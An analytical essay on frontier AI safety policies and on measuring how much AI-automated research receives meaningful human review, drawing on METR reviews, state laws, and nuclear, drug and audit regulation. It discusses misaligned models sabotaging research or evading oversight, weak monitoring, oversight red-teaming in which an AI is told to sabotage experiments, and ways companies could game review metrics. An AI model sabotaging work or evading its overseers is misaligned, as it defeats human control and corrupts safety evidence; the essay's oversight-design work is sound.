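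On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite. The current version has no threshold for entry-level work.

Anthropic dropped the old threshold just as it was struggling to show that it hadn't crossed it, which looks bad. But crossing it would mainly have obliged Anthropic to set out the risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The current policy requires risk reports every three to six months.

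Anthropic also dropped its unconditional promise to stop, which was the bigger loss. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list by itself. It still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model or will soon have one, clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Neither situation includes a close race against a careless rival, when people would be under the most pressure to approve work quickly.

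OpenAI loosened its rules for releasing models in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk but continued to track self-improvement, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

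Google DeepMind moved in the other direction on one point in April 2026, when it added a lower threshold for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. For these models, the company regularly assesses the risk, including in high-risk internal uses. The threshold concerns whether a model could evade its overseers, so it doesn't measure whether they are still checking its work.

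### Tests, trends and sixteen opinions

Most of the evidence behind these decisions concerns what a model can do. A company gives the model research tasks and counts how many it completes. These tests stop being useful once models pass nearly all of them, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best models have reached that point. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low" that month.

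Companies also look at how fast their models are improving. Many things affect that speed, from new chips to extra staff, so they have to work out how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its tests were no longer sufficient to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found problems with the survey's questions, answer options and follow-up, in addition to the small sample and the difficulty of judging AI's effects on one's own work.

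The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even though 45% is far too high to call the risk very low.

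The wording may also have nudged staff towards a reassuring answer. The survey opened by telling them that their replies were a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the participants whose first answers were reassuring. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure on participants in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them.

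METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low if AI couldn't fully automate research. Progress could still accelerate enormously if agents did all of the coding, experiments and analysis while people controlled only the overall direction. A survey about replacing employees could miss this acceleration, because nobody would have to lose their job.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 had shown no ability to automate research in any important field, and the public had been using the model for months without a credible report of it doing so. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

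This is reasonable for a model that is already public, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to use a new model in its own research, because nobody outside the company has used that model yet. METR's conclusion also didn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had when the review came out.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as research spending and gains in algorithmic efficiency. These changes would improve the estimate of what models can do, but they wouldn't measure how well the same 16 people could explain the agents' work they had approved that week.

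### How good are the safeguards?

Companies' risk reports also describe safeguards, including security, monitoring and limits on what agents can do. An outsider would want to know how often these safeguards work, and METR's second review suggests that the public versions of the reports can give too favourable an impression.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that a model with aims of its own might sabotage important work. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low in August. The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give models good aims.

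They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a bigger problem than a rating of "low" suggests. Models' limited ability protects a company only until the models improve, and then the company will have to rely on its safeguards. A low rate of blocked actions is also less reassuring if the monitors miss more than readers believe.

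The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

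Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses such ties and says that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Anthropic's policy bars formal outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and from being related to, romantically involved with or living with its employees. This addresses some of Gyges's objections, but it doesn't give reviewers the power to stop anything. METR's findings are still useful as evidence, and twice they have been less flattering than Anthropic's own account.

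### Does any policy set a minimum for human review?

None of the five companies' policies sets a minimum share of changes that people must review or a minimum level of understanding for the people who approve them, though several clauses come fairly close.

The closest that companies' frontier safety policies come to a measure of human review is a clause in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. A developer whose models could carry out serious sabotage should argue convincingly that they won't, and the argument will probably include "code review to prevent excessive sabotage opportunities for AI models". At the threshold for automated research, the developer should do the same "to a greater degree". But the clause doesn't specify how much code needs review, how careful the review must be, or whether the reviewer has to be human. Anthropic also lists it among the measures it says it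 can't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic promises an "eyes on everything" state for its AI development. The company will keep central logs of all critical activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This monitoring happens after the fact, and a company could carry it out in full without a person reading a single change. Inspectors could still use the logs to find out what people had reviewed, if the logs recorded it.

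Older plans mentioned human approval more directly. In October 2024, Anthropic described security measures that included mandatory code review for production code, employee approval for access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a security team check on infrastructure changes. These measures did require human approval, but only for a narrow set of changes. They were meant to stop people from stealing or tampering with a model, so they wouldn't catch test questions in its training data. Anthropic also called the plans non-binding.

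Companies also make a weaker kind of commitment in risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block an action. Under its policy, Anthropic may depart from the safeguards a risk report describes, including these reviews, but it must disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. "PR reviews" does not necessarily mean reviews by people, since Claude already reviews every proposed change before it merges. In one section of the same report, Claude also reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

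Google DeepMind classes the use of a model to automate AI research as a high-risk internal deployment. Once a model has reached one of the research thresholds, staff can't use it in this way until the governance function has accepted a safety case. The approval covers the decision to start using the model, not the thousands of changes the model then makes. Staff could stop reading what the model produces within months of the approval.

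Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, both approve each risk report and any plans that depend on it. If the company justifies going ahead by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board, must also approve. Whether these human decisions about the company's most important risks count as meaningful review depends on how well the people making them understand reports like the 186-page one from August.

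Anthropic recognises that understanding could fail once AI can automate research. It warns in its policy that AI systems might then do much of the analysis behind the risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It calls for "very high evidentiary standards" in that case, but a standard for evidence doesn't test whether the people reading the evidence can spot a fault in it.

### What the law requires inside a company

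Laws on frontier AI now apply to some models before their release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using models internally. The framework must cover models that get around oversight, and how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

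New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar requirements for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, names four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks but none for automated research. The code calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, and lists the level of human oversight as one of the factors that can affect those risks. But the code applies to models that a company puts on the EU market,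 so it may not cover a model that the company keeps for its own research.

None of these duties includes reporting how many changes people reviewed or how many faults they caught. California's comes closest, because a regulator who reads that a company relies on human review of internal work could reasonably ask for supporting figures.

California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them if they don't. A company that wrote a minimum for human review into its framework would therefore have to meet it. This makes the commitment more credible, but also gives the company a reason not to make it. Anthropic already keeps its legal duties and its voluntary policy in separate documents.

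### Why companies base thresholds on ability

Companies have good reasons to measure what models can do. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum abilities needed to cause it. A model that can't help anyone build a biological weapon is safe in that respect even if its developer is careless, so the company can reserve its strictest safeguards for models that need them. A company can also test abilities before a model does any research, which gives it advance warning, whereas it can count human reviews only once the work is under way.

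Anthropic used to specify lists of controls for future models, but it now considers them "overly rigid" and prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is contained. A required minimum of human review could become rigid in the same way. If automated checks kept improving, reviewers might have to reread code that software had already checked better than they could.

These arguments are most convincing for misuse, where the danger comes from a stranger the company can't watch, so it makes sense to ask what the stranger could do with the model and assume the worst. With automated AI research, the company itself is the user. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge its research thresholds partly from its own record of acceleration. A company with access to that record also has access to its records of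 who reviewed what.

Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". The risk that a serious fault gets through depends on both too. Two companies could give the same model the same research, but one might have people check every change to its safety tests while the other accepts them all unread. Both companies would get identical results on a test of the model's ability.

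## How could the share of material changes that receive meaningful review be measured?

Measuring how much of a company's AI research gets meaningful review requires first deciding where one change ends and the next begins, which changes are material, and how to treat changes that nobody submitted for approval.

### What counts as one change

Pull requests are easy to count, but a single piece of research may be spread over many of them. Suppose an agent revises a training recipe in 14 pull requests. One adds longer examples, another replaces the filter that removes test questions, and the other 12 tidy the code. A reviewer has to see the new examples and the new filter together to notice that test questions are getting through, so the whole revision should count as one change.

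Nuclear plants face the same problem, because US rules let operators make some changes without asking the regulator. In draft guidance, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2016), an industry group, tells operators to assess parts of a project together if they depend on one another or address the same issue. If a digital upgrade to a pump also requires better air conditioning for the electronics, the two count as one change. Operators must assess unconnected changes separately, even if they make them at the same time.

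An AI company could group the pull requests, data edits and runs that serve one purpose and keep unrelated changes separate, so that an edit to a safety test could not pass as part of a large recipe change. Software could propose the groups from agents' logs, and people could check a sample of them.

### Which changes are material

A change is material if it could alter what a model does or what its developers believe about it. The word "could" makes this definition very broad, and financial auditors have had to narrow a similar idea. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats a matter as material if a reasonable person is substantially likely to think it important. For AI research, a change could count as material if a reasonable person who relies on the model, or on the company's claims about it, would be substantially likely to want someone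 to check the change before it took effect.

The SEC's staff accept 5% as a first step in deciding whether an error in financial statements is material, but not as a substitute for judgement. Some companies and auditors had assumed that errors below 5% were immaterial, but a smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit or affects whether the company complies with regulations. In AI research, a one-line code change could raise a model's score just enough to pass a safety test, or lower it just enough to stay under a capability threshold, so a cut-off based on the size of the edit would not work.

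Small errors can also add up. *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors, therefore requires auditors to allow less error in each account than in the accounts as a whole. It also requires lower limits for sensitive items, such as deals in which someone has a conflict of interest. An AI company could similarly treat every edit to a safety test as material, and periodically review the combined effect of many minor edits to a data filter.

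The nuclear rules offer a more mechanical test. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), covers changes to what equipment is designed to do, to how people control it, and to any evaluation showing that it will work. Including evaluations is useful because a similar rule for AI research would cover edits to safety tests.

Under NEI's draft, operators first ask whether a change has any adverse effect on a function described in the plant's safety report, and consider the size of the effect later. Suppose the safety analysis assumes that a backup generator starts within 12 seconds. Slowing it from 10 seconds to 12 needs no further evaluation, but slowing it to 13 does, even if new calculations show that the plant would still be safe. A change with both good and bad effects also needs evaluation. Under the same rule, if an AI company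 promises at least 500 questions in a safety test, cutting the test from 600 questions to 500 would not be material, but cutting it to 490 would be, even if the engineer expected the same result.

This works only if there is a written description to compare the change with. A nuclear plant has its safety report, but a training recipe may change every week, so the company would need to keep an up-to-date description of its recipe, tests and safeguards. People would also have to review changes to that description.

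After a change passes this first screen, the company has to decide how much it matters. The US drug regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR) sorts changes to an approved drug into three tiers by their potential to harm the drug's quality.

| Potential for harm | What the drug company must do | Possible equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get approval before distributing the changed drug | A new training recipe or a weaker safety test |
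| Moderate | Usually give notice 30 days before distribution | An update to code that many experiments share |
| Minimal | Describe the change in its annual report | A faster plotting script |

The drug company must list every change, including the minimal ones, so an inspector can look for changes in the wrong tier. It can also ask the regulator to approve a test procedure in advance, and changes that pass may then qualify for a lighter tier. An AI company could use pre-approved tests for routine work, such as changes meant to make code run faster without altering any results.

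Calling a change material does not mean it is dangerous. In later guidance on reactors, NEI (2024) describes its criteria as a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety". In AI research, too, the label should mean only that a change needs review, or staff will resist it.

### Changes that never reached a gate

If a company counts only the changes that someone submitted for approval, it leaves out those that bypassed the process and overstates the share reviewed. The count should start from the finished work. An inspector could pick a trained model or a reported test result and use the cluster's records to trace the data, code and settings behind it. Any material change with no approval would stay in the total as unreviewed.

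Bodkin and colleagues point out that some work is hard to trace. To learn about AI use on a researcher's own computer, a company needs the researcher's cooperation, audits, close monitoring of the machine, or software that guesses whether AI wrote the code. A secret project could also go uncounted, although a large training run needs computing power that managers already track.

The company can estimate how many changes it has missed by comparing two incomplete lists, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose the approval system lists 800 material changes, and the company finds 500 by tracing back from a sample of models. If 400 of those 500 are also in the approval system, the system recorded 80% of the traced changes. If it recorded the same share of all changes, the total is 800 / 0.8, or 1,000. The two lists contain 900 different changes between them, so about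 100 are on neither. This estimate is too low if changes missing from one list tend to be missing from the other, which is likely if someone is hiding them.

### From coverage to effective gating

A new training recipe should count for more than a small edit to shared code. The company can give each material change a weight that reflects how many serious faults changes of its kind tend to contain. It then needs two shares:

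*c* = weight of the material changes that get meaningful review / weight of all material changes

*d* = serious faults that meaningful review finds and stops / all serious faults in the changes it covers

Suppose a company makes 50 changes to recipes and safety tests, each with a weight of 10, and 500 changes to shared code, each with a weight of 1. It gives meaningful review to 20 of the 50 and 400 of the 500. By a simple count, 420 of the 550 changes, or 76%, got meaningful review. With the weights, *c* is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, because most of the changes to recipes and safety tests, which have the higher weight, did not get meaningful review.

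If faults are spread in proportion to the weights, a share *c* of them lies in properly reviewed changes, and reviewers stop a share *d* of those. If no other approval stops anything, then

effective gating = *c* × *d*

Two imaginary companies show how far this can differ from the share of changes that people approve.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person approves | 95% | 60% |
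| Changes that get meaningful review (*c*) | 30% | 60% |
| Faults that this review stops (*d*) | 40% | 70% |
| Effective gating (*c* × *d*) | 12% | 42% |
| Faults that get past people, out of 100 | 88 | 58 |

Company A has the higher approval figure, but Company B's reviewers stop three and a half times as many faults. Company A could raise its figure to 100% by hurriedly approving the last 5% of its changes, without stopping any more faults. It could also raise *c* to 60% by telling the same reviewers to cover twice as much, but if the faster pace cut *d* to 20%, effective gating would still be 12%. More than half of Company B's serious faults still get past its reviewers, so it also depends heavily on other safeguards.

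Neither assumption behind the formula will hold exactly. A more general version is

effective gating = *f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *e*

where *f* is the share of serious faults that lie in properly reviewed changes, and *e* is the share of the remaining faults that people stop anyway.

At Company A, 65% of changes get a hurried approval. If those approvals stop 5% of the faults in the changes they cover, effective gating rises from 12% to about 15%. How faults are distributed across changes can matter more. If Company A sends its riskiest work to its most careful reviewers, the properly reviewed changes might contain 60% of the faults instead of 30%, and effective gating would be 24% even if hurried approvals stopped nothing. If careful reviewers avoid difficult changes and see only 10% of the faults, effective gating would be 4%.

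The company should therefore check the weights against the faults it later finds. If changes to data filters make up 10% of the total weight but account for 30% of the serious faults found later, the company should give them more weight. Some faults also do far more damage than others, so a company that wants to measure the harm prevented, and not just the number of faults stopped, would have to include damage in both the weights and *d*.

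### Judging which reviews were meaningful

Because no log records *c* directly, an inspector would have to take a random sample of material changes and judge whether each reviewer had what meaningful review requires: information, understanding, time and the freedom to refuse. Understanding is the hardest of these to check.

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits could help. Auditors study a piece of research, then question the researchers responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The researchers may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. The auditors give little notice, to discourage cramming, and look for evidence that the researchers understood the work when they completed it.

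To measure *c*, these audits would have to question whoever had the power to refuse the work. Bodkin and colleagues let different members of the team explain different parts, which is reasonable for a large project, but a team can understand its work even when the person who approved it does not. The audits are also still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards need practical testing.

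Companies could more easily collect signs of attention from agents' logs and code records. Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking how specific people's instructions are, how far they question and correct the agent, how often and how long they inspect its output, how complete and accurate the documentation is, and how they review the code. But they warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding. A reviewer could leave as many comments as last year while understanding much less of the code. These signs are more useful for choosing which changes to audit than for calculating *c*.

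### Estimating the detection rate with seeded faults

A company can estimate *d* by putting known faults into changes waiting for review and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

If Company A's reviewers stop 20 of 50 seeded faults, the estimate of *d* is 40%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54% because the sample is small. Assuming that *c* is known exactly, Company A's effective gating is between about 8% and 16%. If Company B's reviewers stop 35 of 50, its interval for *d* is about 56% to 81%, and its effective gating is between 34% and 49%. Fifty faults at each company are enough to distinguish the two companies, but not to show whether Company A's *d* has risen from 40% to 50%.

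A fault should count as stopped only if the reviewer identifies it and the change doesn't go ahead. Otherwise a reviewer could get credit for refusing the change for a trivial reason. The company also has to record how many sound changes reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses every change would block all 50 faults.

The mix of seeded faults also affects the result. Suppose reviewers stop 70% of faults in ordinary code but only 20% in safety tests, and code makes up 90% of the weight they review and safety tests the other 10%. The true value of *d* is then 65%, but a company that put half of its seeded faults in each kind of work would get 45%, and one that seeded faults only in code would get 70%. A company should either seed faults in proportion to the weight of each kind of work or calculate a separate rate for each kind and combine the rates using those weights.

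**The biggest difficulty is making the seeded faults realistic.** The confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't show whether the faults were too easy to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short programs and gave them to AI reviewers. Some were textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too soon. Others broke only the conventions of a particular field, such as how to divide up an insurance premium. Detection rates for these specialist bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much knowledge the reviewer needed from outside the code. The experiments used only five bugs each and no human reviewers, but people also miss errors that they lack the knowledge to recognise.

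Real faults from the company's past are better to seed than invented ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) traced historical bugs to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. A company that seeded only faults its reviewers had caught before would therefore probably overestimate *d*. It should also seed faults that its reviewers missed, although this still leaves out faults that nobody has found.

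Airports have had the same problem when testing screeners with fake threats. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of fake threats that represent the real ones, allowing for how hard each image is, and pooling a lot of data before judging anyone. If 25 reviewers share 50 seeded faults, each sees two, which is far too few to judge an individual.

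**Reviewers may be more careful if they can tell when a test is happening.** The company should therefore announce that tests take place but not when, and seeded changes have to look like the agents' usual work. Seeding too many faults would also distort the result, because people find more faults when faults are common. A company that makes 2,000 material changes a week could spread 50 seeded faults over a quarter, or one in about every 520 changes. This is far too few to keep reviewers in practice, so a company that also wants to train them needs a separate programme with many more faults, and shouldn't use its results to estimate *d*.

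**Someone has to remove the seeded faults afterwards.** A person outside the reviewing team could keep a list of the faults and a clean version of each change. If a reviewer approves a seeded change, the system holds it and merges the clean version instead. The test's organisers should confirm that all 50 faults are gone, including from any copies that agents made. Faults in training data need particular care because they must be removed before any model learns from them. If approved changes take effect immediately, the company should test its reviewers on a separate copy of the system.

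Seeded faults could also measure effective gating directly. The company could plant faults across all of its material changes in proportion to their weight, including changes that usually get a quick click or no review, instead of testing only careful reviews. The share of faults that people stopped would be the estimate, and nobody would have to decide which reviews were meaningful. If the product of *c* and *d* came to 30% but people stopped only 12% of the seeded faults, the company would know that its inspectors had been too generous or its weights were wrong. The company could still use *c* and *d* to decide whether to review more changes or to review them better. But many of the faults would go into changes with no gate, where they are hardest to remove safely.

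### What companies could already measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research. Most track how much AI does or how fast it is improving, but several could supply part of *c* or *d*.

| Metric | What it records | Use for *c* or *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks | None |
| 2. Comparison trials | How AI, people and mixed teams do on the same tasks | A hint of whether human involvement improves results |
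| 3. Oversight red-teaming | The share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | *d*, if people do the catching |
| 4. Misalignment evaluations | How readily models deceive or sabotage | Helps to set weights |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given result needs each year | None |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps them | None |
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | How AI shaped major decisions, and who oversaw it | *c*, for the largest changes |
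| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including review | The time condition for *c* |
| 9. Defect retrospectives | Which outputs had faults, who reviewed them and when the faults came to light | Both |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Ideas for seeded faults |
| 11. Researcher headcount | How many researchers there are, and how they perform | Limits how much people can review |
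| 12. Use of computing power | How much goes to each activity | May reveal work missing from the count |
| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | None |
| 14. Permission lists | Which actions need human approval | Required approvals only |

Chan and colleagues consider metrics 7, 8 and 14 the most practical starting points for tracking oversight. None of them measures whether a reviewer would catch a fault. They also note that exceptions to permissions might be easy to get, so a permission list may not even show which changes actually required approval.

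Oversight red-teaming is the closest of the 14 metrics to a test with seeded faults. The company tells an AI system to undermine its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden weakness or manipulating a test result. It then reports the percentage of these actions that its oversight detects, overall and for each type of task. The test takes place in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the research systems, to prevent real damage. Chan and colleagues warn that the sandbox makes the test less realistic and that models may act differently there. The result also doesn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

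Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal emphasises automated oversight and does not test whether the people involved understand the work. A company could fix this by recording whether a person or software caught each action. It should also report the result separately from its catch rate for accidental faults. An agent trying to hide a fault can put it where reviewers seldom look, so a company whose reviewers catch 40% of honest mistakes might catch a much smaller share of sabotage.

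**Defect retrospectives** use real faults. The company takes random samples of pull requests, data analyses and monitoring logs from training runs. It records whether and how a person reviewed each item, and how much AI helped with the review. It also records what faults the item had, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before use or after use. If the records also show which reviews were meaningful, they can supply *c* as well as *d*. Chan and colleagues rate this as the most demanding of their oversight metrics, partly because people disagree about what counts as a fault in research.

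A retrospective tends to overestimate *d* because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose meaningful review stopped 30 serious faults, and 20 more came to light later in the same changes. The apparent detection rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If a test with seeded faults gives a *d* of 40%, the 30 faults that reviewers stopped imply a total of 75, so about 25 would still be hidden. Either those 25 exist, or the seeded faults were harder to find than real ones. The company could check by having experts re-examine some of the approved changes.

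Recent work also looks misleadingly good in a retrospective, because its faults have had less time to surface. A company should therefore compare changes over the same period after approval, such as by counting the faults found within six months. Bodkin and colleagues criticise the metric for the delay before faults surface, and for not specifying when automation has gone too far. Seeded faults produce results within weeks, so retrospectives are better used to check those results than to replace them.

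### How a company could game the measure

Once the reported share of changes that receive meaningful review affects what a company may do, the company's staff have a reason to raise that figure without improving the review. Some would do so without meaning to deceive anyone.

Splitting changes can inflate the measured share in two ways. A team could divide a risky change into pieces that each look too small to be material, or it could divide the changes that have been reviewed. For example, if people properly review ten of 20 equally weighted changes, the share is 50%. Splitting each of the reviewed ten into five raises it to 50 out of 60, or 83%. Grouping work by purpose prevents both, as long as the parts share the weight of the whole. In accounting, the SEC's staff don't assume that small misstatements are immaterial if managers made them on purpose, because managers presumably thought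 the result would matter to someone. Evidence that a team split a change to avoid review would likewise be a good reason to treat every piece as material.

**Relabelling changes as minor** removes them from the total. Suppose Company A makes 1,000 equally weighted material changes and properly reviews 300. If it relabels 400 of the unreviewed ones as minor, *c* rises from 30% to 50% and effective gating appears to rise from 12% to 20%, even though the company has reviewed no additional changes.

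The nuclear rules guard against this by requiring operators to give a written reason for each change they make without approval, and to send the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC also inspects how operators apply the rules. Even so, a serious change can be made without approval. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant this way from 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The new generators wore out early, and the NRC blamed vibration caused by changes to their design. A former NRC official said that the company should have asked for approval and that the NRC would not have approved the design.

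After questions from Congress and public interest groups, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether the plant had needed that approval. The NRC had inspected the replacement in 2009 and accepted the company's view. The inspector general found "no assurance" that this view was correct, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. The company may have made an honest mistake, but it decided for itself how much scrutiny its change needed, and the NRC's inspection did not correct that decision.

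An AI company's inspectors could reclassify a random sample of changes labeled minor without seeing the original labels. If four out of 100 turn out to be material and the company has labeled 10,000 changes minor, about 400 material changes are missing from its count of material changes. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly range from about 160 to 980, but even the lower figure would be worth investigating.

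Time spent on a review is more useful for identifying reviews that weren't meaningful than for confirming that a review was. The time a change is open on screen is the easiest measure to fake. If a review counts only when the change has been open for ten minutes, a reviewer can open it and do something else. Software that tracks what is on the screen is harder to cheat, but Chan and colleagues point out that it can't measure mental effort and that staff may object to it on privacy grounds. It would also miss time a reviewer spends thinking about the change away from the screen.

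Seeded faults make faking attention less worthwhile, because a reviewer who wasn't looking at the change will miss them. But a company could game these tests too, by choosing easy faults, hinting at when they will arrive or repeating the test until it gets a good result. Chan and colleagues expect that companies with strong red-teaming results might publish them selectively. An outside body could choose the faults and their timing, and the company could commit in advance to publishing the result.

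## What threshold could be set, and what should happen when it is crossed?

A company that has measured its human review still has to decide what result should make it act, and how. If the result crosses that threshold, the company could be required to report it, admit outside inspectors or stop some of its work. Stopping work is a far greater burden than writing a report, so it should require stronger evidence.

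### Reporting, inspecting and halting

A reporting trigger requires the company to tell a regulator or the public that its review has weakened. A false alarm wastes a few days of someone's time, so an estimate just below the threshold is enough to require a report. An inspection trigger brings in outsiders to examine records and question staff. An inspection takes longer and exposes confidential work, so it should require clearer evidence. A halting limit stops a training run, a release or a team's work until the company fixes the problem. A mistaken halt could leave an expensive computing cluster idle for weeks.

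Seeded faults could supply the evidence for all three. Suppose the floor is that reviewers should stop at least half of serious faults, and testers plant 50 faults each quarter. The triggers might then work as follows:

| Trigger | Faults stopped, out of 50 | Chance of setting it off if reviewers really stop 50% | Chance if they really stop 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 24 or fewer | 44% | Over 99% |
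| Inspection | 20 or fewer | 10% | 95% |
| Halt | 15 or fewer | 0.3% | 57% |

The halting rule almost never stops a company that meets the floor, but in any one quarter it misses 43% of companies whose reviewers stop only 30% of faults. Most of those companies would face an inspection, so inspectors should be able to order a halt once they confirm the problem.

A regulator could instead make the company prove that it meets the floor. With 50 faults, the company would have to stop at least 32 for a 95% confidence interval to lie wholly above half. A company whose reviewers stop 60% of faults on average would fail about two of every three quarterly tests. This burden of proof would be reasonable for work that could do great damage, but the company would need a larger test to have a fair chance of passing.

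If an inspector discovers on the eve of a large training run that nobody reviewed a change to the training data, that alone justifies holding the run for a day, without any statistics. A day's delay is a smaller loss than having to retrain a flawed model. During a longer halt, the company can use the cluster for other work. Fist and colleagues propose that when a risky research activity crosses a threshold, companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers or making automated research safer.

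Triggers also need clear definitions and someone able to act on them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that four years after the US passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents are "critical" enough to report. It also criticises a plan for a US government agency to test models before release, because the agency couldn't block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on the agency's staffing.

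### Separate floors for different kinds of work

A single company-wide percentage would encourage a company to review whichever changes take the least time. Suppose a company makes 1,000 material changes a month. 150 affect training, evaluations or safeguards and take two hours each to review properly, while the other 850 affect shared tools and take 15 minutes each. With 200 hours available, reviewers could check 800 of the tool changes and report 80% without reviewing any of the 150 more serious changes. If they spent those hours on the serious changes instead, they would review 100 and report 10%.

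Counting each of the 150 as ten tool changes would reverse the order, changing the figures to 34% and 43%. But the company could still make up for neglected safeguards by reviewing more tools. Separate floors for each kind of work prevent this and allow a different response for each.

| Kind of work | Possible floor | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Meaningful review of every material change before a large run, and reviewers stop 60% of seeded faults | The run waits |
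| Evaluations | Meaningful review of every material change, and reviewers stop 60% of seeded faults | Nobody may rely on the affected results in a safety decision until someone has rechecked them |
| Safeguards | Meaningful review of every material change, and reviewers stop 70% of seeded faults | The company returns to the last version that people properly reviewed |
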